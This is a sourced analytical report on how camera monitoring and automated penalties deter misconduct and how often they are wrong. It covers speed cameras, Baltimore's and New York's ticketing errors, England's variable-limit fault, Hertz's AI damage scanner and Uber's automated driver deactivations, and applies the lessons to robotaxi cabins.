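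Football stadiums and the top decks of buses are better comparisons, because the people misbehaving there had paid to come in. With cameras, stadiums had 64% fewer thrown objects and buses needed two-thirds fewer seat repairs. Both results should be given less weight, because the stadium figures came from referees, whose reports may be subjective, and Poyner's bus study had no comparison depot. Stadiums also have stewards, so their results don't show how well cameras work without staff.

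Unlike the operator of a street camera, a taxi company has a named account for whoever booked the ride, so the CCTV averages probably understate how well a cabin camera can prevent deliberate acts, such as vaping or cutting a seat, by riders who remember it is there. This applies less to guests the account holder brought along, and the violence results give little reason to expect that a camera will stop a drunken passenger from hitting another.

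Whether cameras prevent misconduct as well as staff do depends on the offence. Named accounts and front-door checks both prevent fare-dodging better than a roving inspector does. For planned damage by a known rider, a camera may well be as effective as a conductor who spent most of the journey on the other deck. The Dutch figures suggest that staff are better at preventing harassment, though no city went without the programme for comparison. Cameras are also much cheaper, so an operator could reasonably accept somewhat more damage in return for not paying a driver, as Manchester's bus company did. Accepting more assaults is harder to justify, because passengers would suffer the harm.

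Robotaxi companies could partly answer this question with Sturman's method. Several of them have run cars with an employee on board before removing them. If inspectors scored the seats of both kinds of car on similar routes, without knowing which was which, the companies would learn what the employee had been preventing. Sturman's scoring took one person five evenings in Manchester in the 1970s.

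## Do automatic penalties change behaviour, and how often are they wrong?

Researchers have studied traffic cameras more than any other automatic penalty. A speed camera records a car's speed and number plate, and the police or the city then send the owner a penalty. This is closer to a robotaxi company charging a rider's account than car park CCTV is, because the penalty goes to an identified person, whereas CCTV rarely identifies a car thief. Traffic cameras have also been in use long enough for auditors, journalists and drivers to find many mistakes.

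### Speed cameras and crashes

*Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths* (Wilson, Willis and colleagues, 2010) is the standard review, and covers 35 studies. It was published by Cochrane, which assesses health evidence. Average speeds at camera sites fell by 1% to 15% relative to comparison sites, and the share of vehicles over the limit fell by 14% to 65%. Near the cameras, crashes of all kinds fell by 8% to 49%, and crashes that killed or seriously injured someone fell by 11% to 44%. All the studies found reductions, but their methods differed so much, and so many of them were weak, that the reviewers declined to give a single figure for the effect.

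Highway authorities tend to put speed cameras where there has just been a run of crashes, so collisions there may fall afterwards anyway, an effect called regression to the mean. To account for this, a study led by Daniel Graham of Imperial College London compared 771 camera sites in eight parts of England with 4,787 randomly chosen points on the same road networks, according to Road Safety GB's *Speed cameras deliver ‘significant reduction in road traffic accidents’* (2017). The study's "doubly robust" method combines a model of which places get cameras with a model of how many collisions to expect at each place, and it gives a sound answer if either model is right. Collisions fell by 30% on average.

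A study by Cheng Keat Tang at the London School of Economics covers a longer period, 1992 to 2016. LSE's *Speed cameras reduce road accidents and traffic deaths, according to new study* (2017) reports that accidents fell by 17% to 39% and deaths by 58% to 68% within 500 metres of a camera. Deaths may have fallen further than accidents because drivers who still crashed were going more slowly. Tang estimated that another 1,000 cameras would prevent about 1,130 collisions and 330 serious injuries a year and save up to 190 lives.

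The evidence for speed cameras is therefore much stronger than the evidence for CCTV against disorder or violence. Speeding is easy to define and measure, and drivers who slow down lose only a few seconds. Wearing a seat belt in a robotaxi is similarly easy to check and to do. There is less reason to expect a fee for being sick to change behaviour.

### Braking at the camera

Drivers respond most where they expect a camera. Tang (2017), in *Do speed cameras save lives?*, found that the benefits of speed cameras were highly localised and faded with distance, with suggestive evidence of more collisions further away. Some drivers probably brake for a camera they know about, then speed up to make up the time. The deterrence model predicts this, because the chance of detection is high for only a short stretch of road. A robotaxi's cabin camera covers the whole trip, so the rider has no unmonitored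 stretch in which to behave differently.

Red-light cameras have a different side effect. The College of Policing summarises a review of 38 studies, most of them American:

| Outcome | Change with red-light cameras |
|---|---|
| Drivers running red lights | −61% |
| Right-angle (side) crashes | −24% |
| Right-angle crashes with injuries | −29% |
| All crashes with injuries | −20% |
| Rear-end crashes | +19% |

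Red-light cameras can make drivers brake hard when the light changes, and the car behind may not stop in time. *Recent Evidence on Red Light Camera Safety Effects* (Goldenbeld et al., 2019) examined 18 newer studies and found the same pattern, with total crashes down 12%. On these figures the cameras are worth having, because injuries fall overall. But an operator that counted only red-light running would have missed the extra rear-end crashes. Taxi fees could cause similar unrecorded harm. A passenger who feels sick might get out on a busy road to avoid a $150 charge, and the operator would record only that the seat was clean.

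There is much less evidence on what happens when cameras are removed. The foreword to Allsop (2010), a review of speed camera effectiveness for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, makes the plausible but untested prediction that speeds and accidents would rise if the authorities switched the cameras off. In Haifa, parents did not return to their earlier punctuality when day-care centres dropped the fine for lateness, but that fine had increased lateness in the first place.

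Where speed cameras stay in place, fines should fall as drivers learn to slow down. NYU Tandon's *Speed cameras across Baltimore are issuing fewer tickets* reports that the city's 150 or more cameras brought in $15 million in fines through July 2025, down 30% since 2021, and that crashes also fell 30%. The Baltimore figures have no comparison city, so other causes could explain part of the fall in crashes. Kaan Ozbay, a transport researcher at New York University, found that speed cameras cut crashes in New York City by 14%.

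### From detection to appeal

An automatic penalty is correct only if the operator gets several steps right in a row, and real systems have failed at each step.

- Detection. The device must record what actually happened. In September 2026 Ireland's state auditor reported on faults in two fixed speed cameras. Cunningham (2026), in *C&AG*, puts the number of speeding offences that these faults invalidated at more than 2,700, with hundreds of thousands of euro in fines.
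- Identification. The operator must link the event to the right person. A number plate identifies a car, not its driver. A robotaxi company knows who booked each trip, but if a cleaner finds a stain at the end of the day, any of twenty riders could have left it.
- Rule. The system must apply the rule in force at that place and time. England's variable speed-limit cameras compared drivers' speeds with a limit that had already changed.
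- Charge. The penalty must be due, and for the right amount. New York sent out about 3,000 bus-lane tickets during a period when drivers were supposed to get only warnings.
- Appeal. Someone must be able to put the other errors right. Appeals catch only the mistakes that customers notice and think worth contesting.

Small errors at each step of an automatic penalty add up. If detection, identification, rule and charge are each right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the penalty is right 0.99⁴ ≈ 96% of the time. About one penalised customer in 25 would be charged wrongly, even though the supplier could truthfully advertise its detector as 99% accurate.

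### Rare violations and false alarms

Precision is low when violations are rare, and a formula shows by how much. Let r be the share of rides with a violation, s the share of violations that the detector catches, and f the share of clean rides that it wrongly flags. Then

precision = (r × s) ÷ (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

If 100 of 100,000 rides involve a real violation, a detector that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of clean rides produces 95 true flags and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its flags are correct. Even if it caught all 100 violations, that share would still be about 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

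The same detector is far more precise where violations are common. If 5% of rides included one, it would produce 4,750 true flags and 950 false ones, a precision of 83%. A device that works well on a road full of speeding drivers can therefore do badly in taxis, where most people follow the rules. An operator that tests its detector on staged clips, half of them showing somebody vaping, will learn very little about how many riders it would wrongly charge.

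Human review can rescue a detector like this, if the reviewers really review. Suppose one reviewer passes 98% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, while another passes 98% of everything:

| Who decides | Real violations penalised | Clean rides penalised | Share of penalties that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Careful reviewer | 93 | 50 | 65% |
| Reviewer who approves nearly everything | 93 | 979 | 9% |

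The careful reviewer spares about 950 innocent riders a penalty and wrongly dismisses two real cases. The other reviewer changes almost nothing and still costs the company a salary. In both cases, the company can say that a human checks every penalty. An operator could tell the two apart by adding known false alarms to the queue and counting how many each reviewer approves.

Reviewers' workload matters too. Jalopnik's *New York City's $83 Million AI Bus Cameras* reports that the city's red-light, speed and bus-lane cameras issue more than 40,000 violations a day, and that the Department of Transportation says a person reviews every one. If each review took 30 seconds, the reviews would take about 333 hours a day, or the full shifts of nearly 50 people. The department declined to say how many reviewers it has.

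Even a careful reviewer can catch only errors that are visible in the evidence. For example, a photograph of a stain does not show which rider made it, and a speeding record with the wrong limit looks the same as a correct one.

### Baltimore's speed cameras

Xerox State and Local Solutions owned and ran Baltimore's 83 speed cameras, which issued $40 tickets. In 2012 the *Baltimore Sun* revealed that at least seven were prone to ticketing drivers who had not been speeding. According to CityLab's *A Plan to Fix Baltimore's Speed Cameras By Reversing the Incentives* (2014), Xerox acknowledged only five faulty cameras, and the city put the error rate at "one-quarter of one percent".

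Xerox told a mayoral task force that five Baltimore speed cameras had an error rate of 5.2%. By then the cameras had issued at least 15,000 tickets, worth $600,000. *Some Baltimore Speed Cameras Shuttered After Errors*, a press account, describes the rate as the share of passing cars wrongly ticketed, about one in 20. If it was instead a share of tickets, which seems more likely, about 780 of the 15,000 were wrong. If it was a share of passing cars, most of the tickets could have been wrong.

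The city also commissioned an audit of the system's 2012 performance from the consultancy URS. Broadwater and Calvert (2014), in *Secret audit found city speed cameras had high error rates*, reported that URS found an error rate of more than 10%, 40 times what officials had claimed. The city had received the findings the previous April but refused to give them to council members who asked. Techdirt's *Secret Audit Of Baltimore's Speed Cams* (2014) repeats a widely reported estimate: the city issued roughly 700,000 tickets in the 2012 fiscal year, and if 10% were wrong, 70,000 drivers paid $2.8 million they did not owe. That estimate assumes the audit's error rate held for the whole year's tickets, which nobody has checked in full.

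In *Statement On Reports Of Secret Audit Of City's Speed Camera Program* (2014), a spokesman for the Baltimore Mayor's Office called the audit inconclusive. He denied that the city had tried to keep the public in the dark, saying it had taken the cameras offline because of the errors.

Baltimore later started again with new cameras. *Baltimore, Maryland Speed Cams Generate 24,237 Bogus Tickets*, an article on a website that campaigns against traffic cameras, cites a city comptroller's report that found an error rate of at least 2.9% over ten months. If that rate and the count in the title are both right, the system generated about 836,000 tickets in that time. The error rate was less than a third of what URS had found, but it still meant about 80 wrong tickets a day.

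### New York's bus-mounted cameras

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs New York's buses, has fitted many of them with cameras from Hayden AI. Software looks for cars that are double-parked or blocking bus lanes or stops. The MTA says bus-lane speeds rise by 5% on average once the cameras are on.

OPB's *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* (2025) describes a driver named Han who parked legally but received more than ten tickets by post, three of them on one day. Han first fought them in court with little success, then went to the local television station WNBC, after which letters of apology arrived. The MTA blamed a "programming error" by Hayden AI for about 800 mistaken tickets, separate from the 3,000 or so that went out during the 60-day warning period.

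Software errors of this kind can penalise the same person repeatedly. A traffic warden might wrongly ticket a legally parked car once, but a camera with a wrong setting will ticket it whenever a bus goes by. New York's escalating fines make this worse. The City of New York's *MTA bus camera violations* lists a fine of $50 for the first offence in 12 months, $100 for the second and so on up to $250 for the fifth and every later one. Han's tickets cost hundreds of dollars in all, but on the full scale ten tickets in a year would come to $2,000. The increases are meant for people who ignore earlier penalties, but they can also fall on someone whose street the software has misread.

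Human reviewers were supposed to catch such cases. The hundreds of wrong bus-lane tickets came from two routes, the M79 and the Bx35, so counting tickets by route might have exposed the problem. The city declined to say how its reviewers had missed the errors.

### England's variable speed limits

On some English motorways, the road operator, National Highways, adjusts the speed limit to suit the traffic, and cameras enforce the limit shown on electronic signs. After an upgrade that began in 2019, some cameras lagged behind the signs. Highways News' *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for speeding* puts the delay at about ten seconds. In its example, a sign has gone up to 60 mph but the camera is still enforcing 40, so a driver doing 55 is within the limit but is recorded as speeding.

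The transport minister Lightwood, in *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, told Parliament in December 2025 that this had happened about 2,650 times since 2021, out of roughly 6 million activations. That error rate, 0.04%, is far lower than Baltimore's. The low rate is also why the fault lasted so long. Spread over 154 cameras, the errors came to about 17 per camera in more than four years, so no single camera would have looked broken.

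The government's guidance, *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*, explains that the operator supplies the equipment, while the police examine the data and decide whether to prosecute. The police evidently missed the lag for years. It came to light because a driver on the M5 challenged a speeding offence.

The operator was then slow to act. *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026) quotes the Westall report, an independent review that the government published in November 2026. National Highways first heard of a problem in January 2025 and told the public in December. The review lists ten missed opportunities in between, and the causes it gives include limited use of data, wrong assumptions about the scale of the fault, and "voices not heard".

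Ministers learned on 13 October that the fault was national, and four days later National Highways had its supplier stop sending variable-limit data to the police. Lightwood said the government chose not to announce this until it had an approved solution, because it feared the news would change how people drove. For about two months, the variable-limit cameras were therefore only a deterrent, like the dummy cameras on the buses in the north of England. National Highways also planned to put extra traffic officers on the roads to make up for the failed system.

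Police chiefs told the affected forces to cancel prosecutions in progress, whether or not the lag had affected them. GB News' *Labour moves to correct a major speed camera error* reported that more than 36,000 drivers had been told their speed-awareness courses were cancelled, about 14 for each of the 2,650 known errors. Most of them had presumably been speeding. An "extremely small number" of drivers had wrongly lost their licences.

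The 0.04% figure covers only the fault that National Highways looked for. Ames reports that later tests found a possible second fault from the same upgrade, and that the Home Office withdrew the cameras' type approval, the certificate that lets police use a device's readings as evidence. Jervis (2026), in *154 speed cameras deactivated as drivers are wrongly fined*, notes that this in effect makes the cameras unusable for catching speeding drivers. Researchers could now get the missing measurement of what happens when cameras are withdrawn by comparing traffic speeds on these English roads while the cameras worked, while drivers only thought they did, and after everyone knew they did not.

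### Hertz's damage scans

The car-rental company Hertz began using scanners from UVeye, a technology company, to photograph cars and find new damage with AI. In 2025 The Drive's *This Is What Happens When Hertz's AI Scanner Finds Damage* described a customer named Patrick, who rented from Hertz's Thrifty brand and was billed for a scuffed wheel. Senator Blumenthal's office (2025) raised the case in a letter to Hertz. Fees made up much of the $440 bill. Hertz offered a discount for paying within seven days, but its chatbot could only flag a case for a person to review later, and an email could take ten days to get an answer, so a customer who waited for one could lose the discount.

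Another customer went back to the car after getting a damage notice and could see nothing wrong with it. In Information Age's *Hertz faces backlash over AI car scanners*, the customer recalls that branch staff blamed the scanner and said they had no control over the claim. Hertz still had attendants at the counter, but it no longer let them judge damage claims, which is what this customer needed them to do.

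Hertz defended its damage scanner mainly by telling CBS News that it had scanned more than 675,000 rentals and that over 97% showed no billable damage. That leaves up to about 20,000 with damage to bill, and the 97% figure doesn't measure how many of those bills were right. If the scanner wrongly flagged just 1% of undamaged cars, more than 6,600 of the bills, about a third, would be mistakes. Hertz may well do much better than that, but outsiders can't know unless it publishes the share of bills it cancelled after a proper check.

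Nancy Mace, who chaired a congressional subcommittee on technology, wrote that Hertz was apparently the only US rental company billing for damage without human review, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Investigates Use of Artificial Intelligence for Car Rental Damage Assessments*. Sixt was using damage scanners at some locations, Avis described its process as "human-led", and Enterprise said it did not use the scanners at its rental locations.

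### What came out, and who gained

The four operators differed a good deal in what they admitted and what they gave back:

| | Errors the operator admitted | Repayment | Who collected the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 0.25% of tickets, while an unpublished audit found over 10% | City says it voided wrong tickets and refunded drivers | The city, $40 a ticket |
| New York | About 3,800 tickets | MTA says it reversed all of them and is refunding payments | Public authorities, $50 to $250 a ticket |
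| England | About 2,650 of 6 million activations | Government promised refunds and removal of licence points | Public authorities |
| Hertz | No figure | No total | Hertz |

England disclosed the most, including the number of errors, the total number of cases and an independent review, but all of it came late. It also went furthest on repayment. The minister Lord Hendy told the House of Lords that drivers with evidence of other costs, such as those of losing a licence, could raise them with National Highways (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Hertz disclosed the least. The House Oversight Committee (2025) wrote to the company that it was unclear how the scanning system priced damage or how often Hertz stood by its assessments.

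In all four cases, the first public sign of trouble came from outside the operator: a newspaper, a television station, a driver with a legal challenge, and customers who complained to the press. Han tried the official appeal but got further with WNBC. None of the four operators has said that it found its errors by routinely rechecking uncontested penalties.

Financial interest in penalties also varied. National Highways supplies the cameras but does not decide who pays, and British speed cameras have not raised much money. According to Allsop's report, each £60 penalty in 2006–7 left a surplus of £4 after the cost of running the cameras. CityLab blamed Baltimore's troubles on a badly designed contract and described a plan to reverse the contractor's incentives. Hayden AI has an $83 million contract to install and maintain more than a thousand camera systems in New York.

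Paying a supplier per camera instead of per ticket removes its incentive to issue more tickets, but leaves other bad incentives. New York pays nearly $4,000 a month to maintain each mobile speed camera that it gets from Verra Mobility, which also supplied the faulty English ones. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation's Speed Camera* found that the city had overpaid Verra by $107,483 for cameras that were relocated, inactive or offline. The overpayment wasted public money but did not cause anyone to be wrongly ticketed.

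Hertz had the most direct financial interest, because it billed its own customers and kept the money. It could probably also influence how much damage the scanners flagged, since UVeye told CBS News that it calibrates them to different levels of damage "based on the client". A robotaxi company that sets its own cleaning fees is in much the same position.

Rechecking a random sample of penalties, whether or not anyone appealed, would reveal high error rates with little work. If URS was right about Baltimore, a sample of 100 tickets would have contained about ten wrong ones. Sampling would not have worked in England, because 1,000 activations would more likely than not have included no errors, and a checker using the same record as the police would have seen the same wrong limit. Finding faults that rare requires automatically comparing the camera's limit with the sign's on every activation.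 In *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025), National Highways announced a data check to prevent wrong prosecutions, six years after the upgrade began.

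## What monitoring has done in ride-hailing

Ride-hailing companies kept the driver and added monitoring, much of it aimed at the driver. Their experience shows what recording adds when an attendant is already in the car, and who is harmed when the monitoring is wrong.

On an Uber trip, the app tracks the car from pick-up to drop-off, and the rider and driver rate each other afterwards. Before they start work, drivers and couriers may have to photograph their faces so that software can check who is using the account. Drivers can film the cabin with their phones or their own dashcams, and either the rider or the driver can record sound.

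### Who starts a recording, and who can open it

Uber offers a video recording feature called Record My Ride to selected drivers in the United States and Latin America. Once a driver switches it on, the phone records video and sound on every trip, starting near the pick-up point and stopping 20 seconds after the trip ends. Uber notifies riders that the driver will record. Riders and drivers can also record sound alone by pressing a button in the app's safety menu. Uber doesn't alert the other person when this recording starts, but it shows a message beforehand that someone may record the trip, and anyone who objects can cancel.

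The phone encrypts the recording and deletes it after seven days. Neither the rider nor the driver can play it, because only Uber has the key, and Uber gets the recording only if the person who made it attaches it to a safety report. A member of Uber's safety team then reviews it. Police can ask Uber for recordings it has received, but it holds none from ordinary trips. Under the small print, Uber may make an exception for limited tests of new features after telling the people involved.

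Uber lets drivers register their own dashcams and upload clips as evidence. Its encryption covers only recordings made in the app, so a driver can presumably take dashcam footage of passengers home and watch it.

| | Who starts it | Who can open it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound on a phone | Rider or driver | Uber, if the person who recorded it attaches it to a report | 7 days |
| Video on the driver's phone | Driver, for every trip once switched on | Uber, if the driver attaches it to a report | 7 days |
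| Driver's own dashcam | Driver | Driver, and Uber if the driver uploads it | Up to the driver |
| Cabin camera in a Waymo | Waymo, on every trip | Waymo's staff | As long as Waymo's purposes reasonably require |

If an Uber records a passenger crying on the way home from hospital, nobody can open the file, and it is deleted within a week. Uber cannot train a model on it or search it months later. This design removes much of the privacy objection to cabin cameras.

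Whoever makes the recording decides whether it becomes evidence. A driver who assaults a rider is unlikely to submit the video and can delete it. The rider would need their own recording, and the feature available to riders captures only sound. Recording can also stop during a trip. An iPhone stops filming when the driver opens another app, and recording ends when the battery falls below 25% or the phone overheats. Nobody can watch live, so any help during the trip has to come from the people in the car or someone they call.

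The operator of a driverless taxi could also lock its recordings and open them only after a complaint, a call or an emergency alert. It would be harder to copy Uber's position as at least partly a third party when a rider and a driver disagree. In a dispute over a robotaxi's cleaning fee, the company that controls access to the recording also charged the fee.

### Routes

The clearest evidence that monitoring improved drivers' behaviour concerns the routes they took. *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?* (Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi, 2021) compared Uber and taxi trips in New York, matched by starting point, destination and time so that both drivers faced the same streets and traffic. Moral hazard is economists' term for the temptation to take advantage of someone who cannot see what you are doing.

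On airport routes with a metered fare, taxi drivers covered 8% more distance on average than matched Uber drivers. The gap was wider for passengers from out of town, who were the least likely to notice a detour. It did not appear on airport trips with a flat fare, where a longer route earns the driver nothing extra, or on short trips within Manhattan, where a taxi driver earns more by dropping the passenger quickly and finding another. The longer routes also generally took more time, so the taxi drivers were not going farther to avoid traffic.

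Uber differs from a taxi in that the app suggests a route, the rider can follow the car on a map, and the rider rates the driver at the end, so the study does not isolate the effect of tracking. Better navigation might explain part of the 8%, but it does not explain well why the gap appeared where taxi drivers had most to gain. Monitoring suits detours, as it does speeding, because the company can measure them on every trip and drivers lose very little by stopping.

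### Reports of assault

It is much harder to tell whether monitoring has made trips safer. Uber's US safety reports list 5,981 reported cases of the most serious kinds of sexual assault in 2017 and 2018, 3,824 in 2019 and 2020, and 2,717 in 2021 and 2022. The number fell partly because people took far fewer rides during the pandemic, but Uber calculated that the rate also fell, by 44% between the first period and the last. Riders were accused in nearly half of the cases in the first report, so recordings may protect drivers as much as passengers.

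Those counts cover only five categories of assault. In *Uber's Festering Sexual Assault Problem*, Emily Steel of *The New York Times* (2025) used court records to show that Uber had received 400,181 reports of sexual assault or misconduct in the United States over the same six years. The 12,522 reports Uber had published were about 3% of that total. Uber replied that about three-quarters of the 400,181 reports concerned less serious conduct, such as flirting or remarks about someone's appearance, and that the reports came from 6.3 billion trips.

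Even a full count would measure reports, which depend on two things:

reports = incidents × share of incidents that people report

Suppose 1,000 assaults take place in a year and victims report 20% of them, or 200. The company then introduces recording. Assaults fall by a fifth to 800, but victims now expect the company to believe them and report 30%, so reports rise by a fifth to 240. Reports could also fall without any drop in assaults if victims lost faith in the company and stopped reporting. Police records posed the same problem in the Cambridge CCTV study.

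Uber tells drivers that recording "encourages safe behaviour" but gives no figure to support this. It could produce one by comparing areas where it has introduced the feature with areas where it has not yet done so, as Priks compared Stockholm's subway stations with and without cameras. It would need at least one measure that does not depend on anyone filing a report, such as a survey of a random sample of riders and drivers.

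### Faked vomit

Riders have paid for some of the errors. *Uber Drivers Are Committing 'Vomit Fraud' to Pocket Cleanup Fee* (Moore, 2018) summarised a *Miami Herald* investigation into drivers who claimed cleaning fees for messes that never happened. Drivers often sent Uber faked photographs, and Uber added $80 to $150 to the rider's bill without asking them first. One rider was billed for cleaning although the driver had never picked them up. Another got her money back, but Uber closed her account. A Florida driver told the newspaper that the fraud worked because so many passengers never check their card statements.

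These drivers also have named accounts, which ought to make them easy to deter. Suppose an Uber account is worth $20,000 a year to a driver and a false claim brings in $150. A driver who cares only about money should refuse to cheat if the chance of losing the account is above 0.75%. Moore still describes the scam as growing. The most likely reason is that drivers believed Uber would rarely check, though some may have thought they could easily move to another app.

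Examining the photographs would sometimes have been enough to show that a charge for a mess was wrong. Uber charged Meredith Mandel $200 and later refunded her. The photographs showed a mess on the dashboard, the floor mat and the driver's door, but Fortune reported that she and her friends had been sitting in the back. The mess was also only on surfaces that were easy to wipe, and its colour did not match what they had eaten. The driver maintained that the passengers were drunk. Uber said that it investigates wrong charges and refunds them, but in this case it charged first and investigated after a complaint.

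In principle, recording could prevent most of this fraud. A driver who films every trip has video of the back seat up to 20 seconds after the rider leaves, and Uber could refuse a cleaning claim from such a driver unless it included the video. Uber's instructions to drivers cover attaching recordings to safety reports but not to cleaning claims. The rider's sound recording is little use because it cannot show that the seat was clean. Asking the rider before charging would cost Uber almost nothing, and riders could protect themselves by photographing the seat as they leave.

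### Drivers locked out of the app

A false alarm usually costs a rider a fee. It can cost a driver their income, and drivers face far more checks. Suppose software wrongly flags one trip in 2,000. Someone who takes 20 trips a year has a 1% chance of at least one false flag in that year. For a driver who makes 2,000 trips, the chance is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^2,000 ≈ 63%

Survey evidence suggests that companies commonly deactivate workers wrongly, shutting them out of the app. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of app workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those, or roughly one in seven of all those surveyed, said that the company had later cleared them. The workers described their own cases and may not have known whether software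 or a person had made the decision. But the figure excludes anyone who was wrongly deactivated and never cleared.

Software can also mistake an innocent detour for a dishonest one, since a driver going around a closed road may look the same on a map as one padding the fare. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over its treatment of drivers in Europe between 2018 and 2022. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reports for Reuters that Uber suspended some drivers when its systems flagged them for taking unnecessary detours or accepting trips without meaning to finish them. The tracking that probably helped to shorten New York routes can therefore also lead to drivers losing work.

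The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber's systems automatically deactivated drivers for low customer ratings, permanently if the ratings stayed low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026). The French regulator, CNIL, received the original complaint, which was made on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority says Uber has since stopped the practice.

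Uber disputes much of this and has appealed. It told Reuters that the fraud suspensions were usually brief, that a person reviewed any permanent deactivation for fraud, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It also said that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one reason, and leaves out every suspension for suspected fraud. The authority has not published its own count of affected drivers, as PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot judge how many mistakes there were.

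Workers can also be penalized through ratings for somebody else's mistake. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Delivery migrant workers incl. from Bangladesh, Türkiye allegedly subjected to deactivations*, US couriers report losing accounts over low ratings from customers when the restaurant had left something out of the order. A ride-hailing driver could presumably lose stars for a traffic jam. Fear of a low rating can also make people less safe. Drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they had accepted rides they thought unsafe, because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. As with the extra rear-end crashes at red-light cameras, the monitoring would miss this harm, since the company's own figures would show only that the driver had taken the trip.

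### The face check

Pa Edrissa Manjang began delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. To work, he had to take photographs of his face, and he repeatedly had trouble with the software that checked them. In 2021 Uber Eats removed him from the platform, saying it had found "continued mismatches". The EHRC, Britain's equality regulator, helped to pay for his claim that the checks were racially discriminatory, according to its *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*.

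Manjang filed the claim in October 2021. Uber asked the employment tribunal to dismiss it or make him pay a deposit to continue, and the tribunal refused. The two sides settled in March 2024, before a 17-day hearing planned for that November. By then he was working for Uber Eats again, but the company had never fully explained why it had let him back.

BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly* (2024), a law firm's newsletter, notes that because of the settlement, no tribunal will test whether the software was racially biased in this case. Uber argued that part of what happened was a human error unrelated to Manjang's race. The Independent's *Uber Eats driver wins payout over discriminatory facial recognition checks* reports that Uber denied that automated face verification had caused him to lose access, and said its checks include "robust human review".

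Manjang's case shows how hard it is for a worker to find out what went wrong with a face check, though one case cannot show how often the checks fail. He needed a regulator, a trade union, two solicitors and a barrister, and two and a half years later he still had no full explanation. A dispatcher who knew a driver would probably recognise him with a new beard, but some of the US couriers said that the software had stopped recognising them after they changed their appearance.

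### What counts as human review

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined what Uber's human review had involved. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* describes three linked cases brought by drivers from Britain and one driver from Portugal. Four drivers challenged Uber's decision to dismiss them for alleged fraud. Six others wanted Uber to disclose the data it held about them, and three made similar requests to the ride-hailing company Ola Cabs.

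Uber told the court that after software signalled possible fraud, members of its risk team in Kraków, Poland, investigated each case by hand. The judges found that this review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody had heard the drivers' side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court could not point to any case in which the risk team had contacted a blocked driver and talked with them before deciding.

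If the review was symbolic, the decision was solely automated, and Article 22 protected the drivers. The London barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023), one of whose members advised the drivers' lawyer, notes that the ruling overturned a lower court's finding in Uber's favour. WageIndicator ends its summary by saying the opposite, that people had meaningfully intervened in every case. This is probably a mistake, because it conflicts with the reasoning described earlier in the summary and with a later ruling by the Amsterdam District Court.

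The appeal court also ordered Uber to explain how it had reached its decisions. Both companies had argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets and help people get round their fraud checks. The second argument has some merit, since a driver who knows exactly which detours trigger a flag can stay just below the limit. But the judges considered it disproportionate to explain nothing when people were losing their work. Uber had to tell drivers which factors it had used and roughly how much each one counted, but it did not have to publish the software.

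Uber did not comply. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU), which supported the case, says that Uber sent two of the drivers only more information about the human review. In October 2023 the district court ordered Uber to pay them €584,000, or €4,000 a day for 146 days, with no cap if the delay continued. The EU agency Eurofound's record of the case, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), confirms the sums. Uber maintained that its reviews had been meaningful and that the April rulings concerned a few drivers in very specific circumstances.

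A mistaken dismissal can also lead to the loss of a driver's licence before a court corrects it. In an earlier case, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber to take back six drivers, in a default judgment given because Uber had not defended itself. Uber had reported one of the dismissals to London's transport regulator as a matter of routine, and the regulator revoked the driver's licence. According to ADCU's *Dutch & UK courts order Uber to reinstate 'robo-fired' drivers*, a London magistrates' court ordered the regulator to give it back. Until then, the driver could not have made up the lost income by driving for another company in London.

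### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further than Article 22 for people who work through apps, of whom there are about 43 million in the EU. Under Article 22, a company can try to show that a person took some part in a decision. Under the directive, as Simet and Bacciarelli explain, only a human being may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker. It also sets these rules for monitoring:

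- Companies must tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them and make decisions about them.
- Workers can ask a person to review a significant decision and can contest the result. The company must give written reasons for suspending or closing an account, no later than the day it does so, and answer a request for review within two weeks.
- Reviewers must have the training and authority to overrule the software, and the company may not dismiss or punish them for doing so.
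- Companies may not process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state.
- Companies may not identify a worker by searching a database of many people's faces. They may still compare a worker's face with that worker's own earlier photograph, so checks like the one Manjang failed can continue.

The rule about reviewers matters most, because Uber could already say that people in Kraków made the decisions. A reviewer whose boss counts cases closed per hour will probably agree with the software, whatever the law says about who decides. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority wrote in draft guidance in 2025 that reviewers need real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when a case calls for it. An inspector could check whether they do by asking how often each reviewer disagrees with the software and looking closely at anyone who never does.

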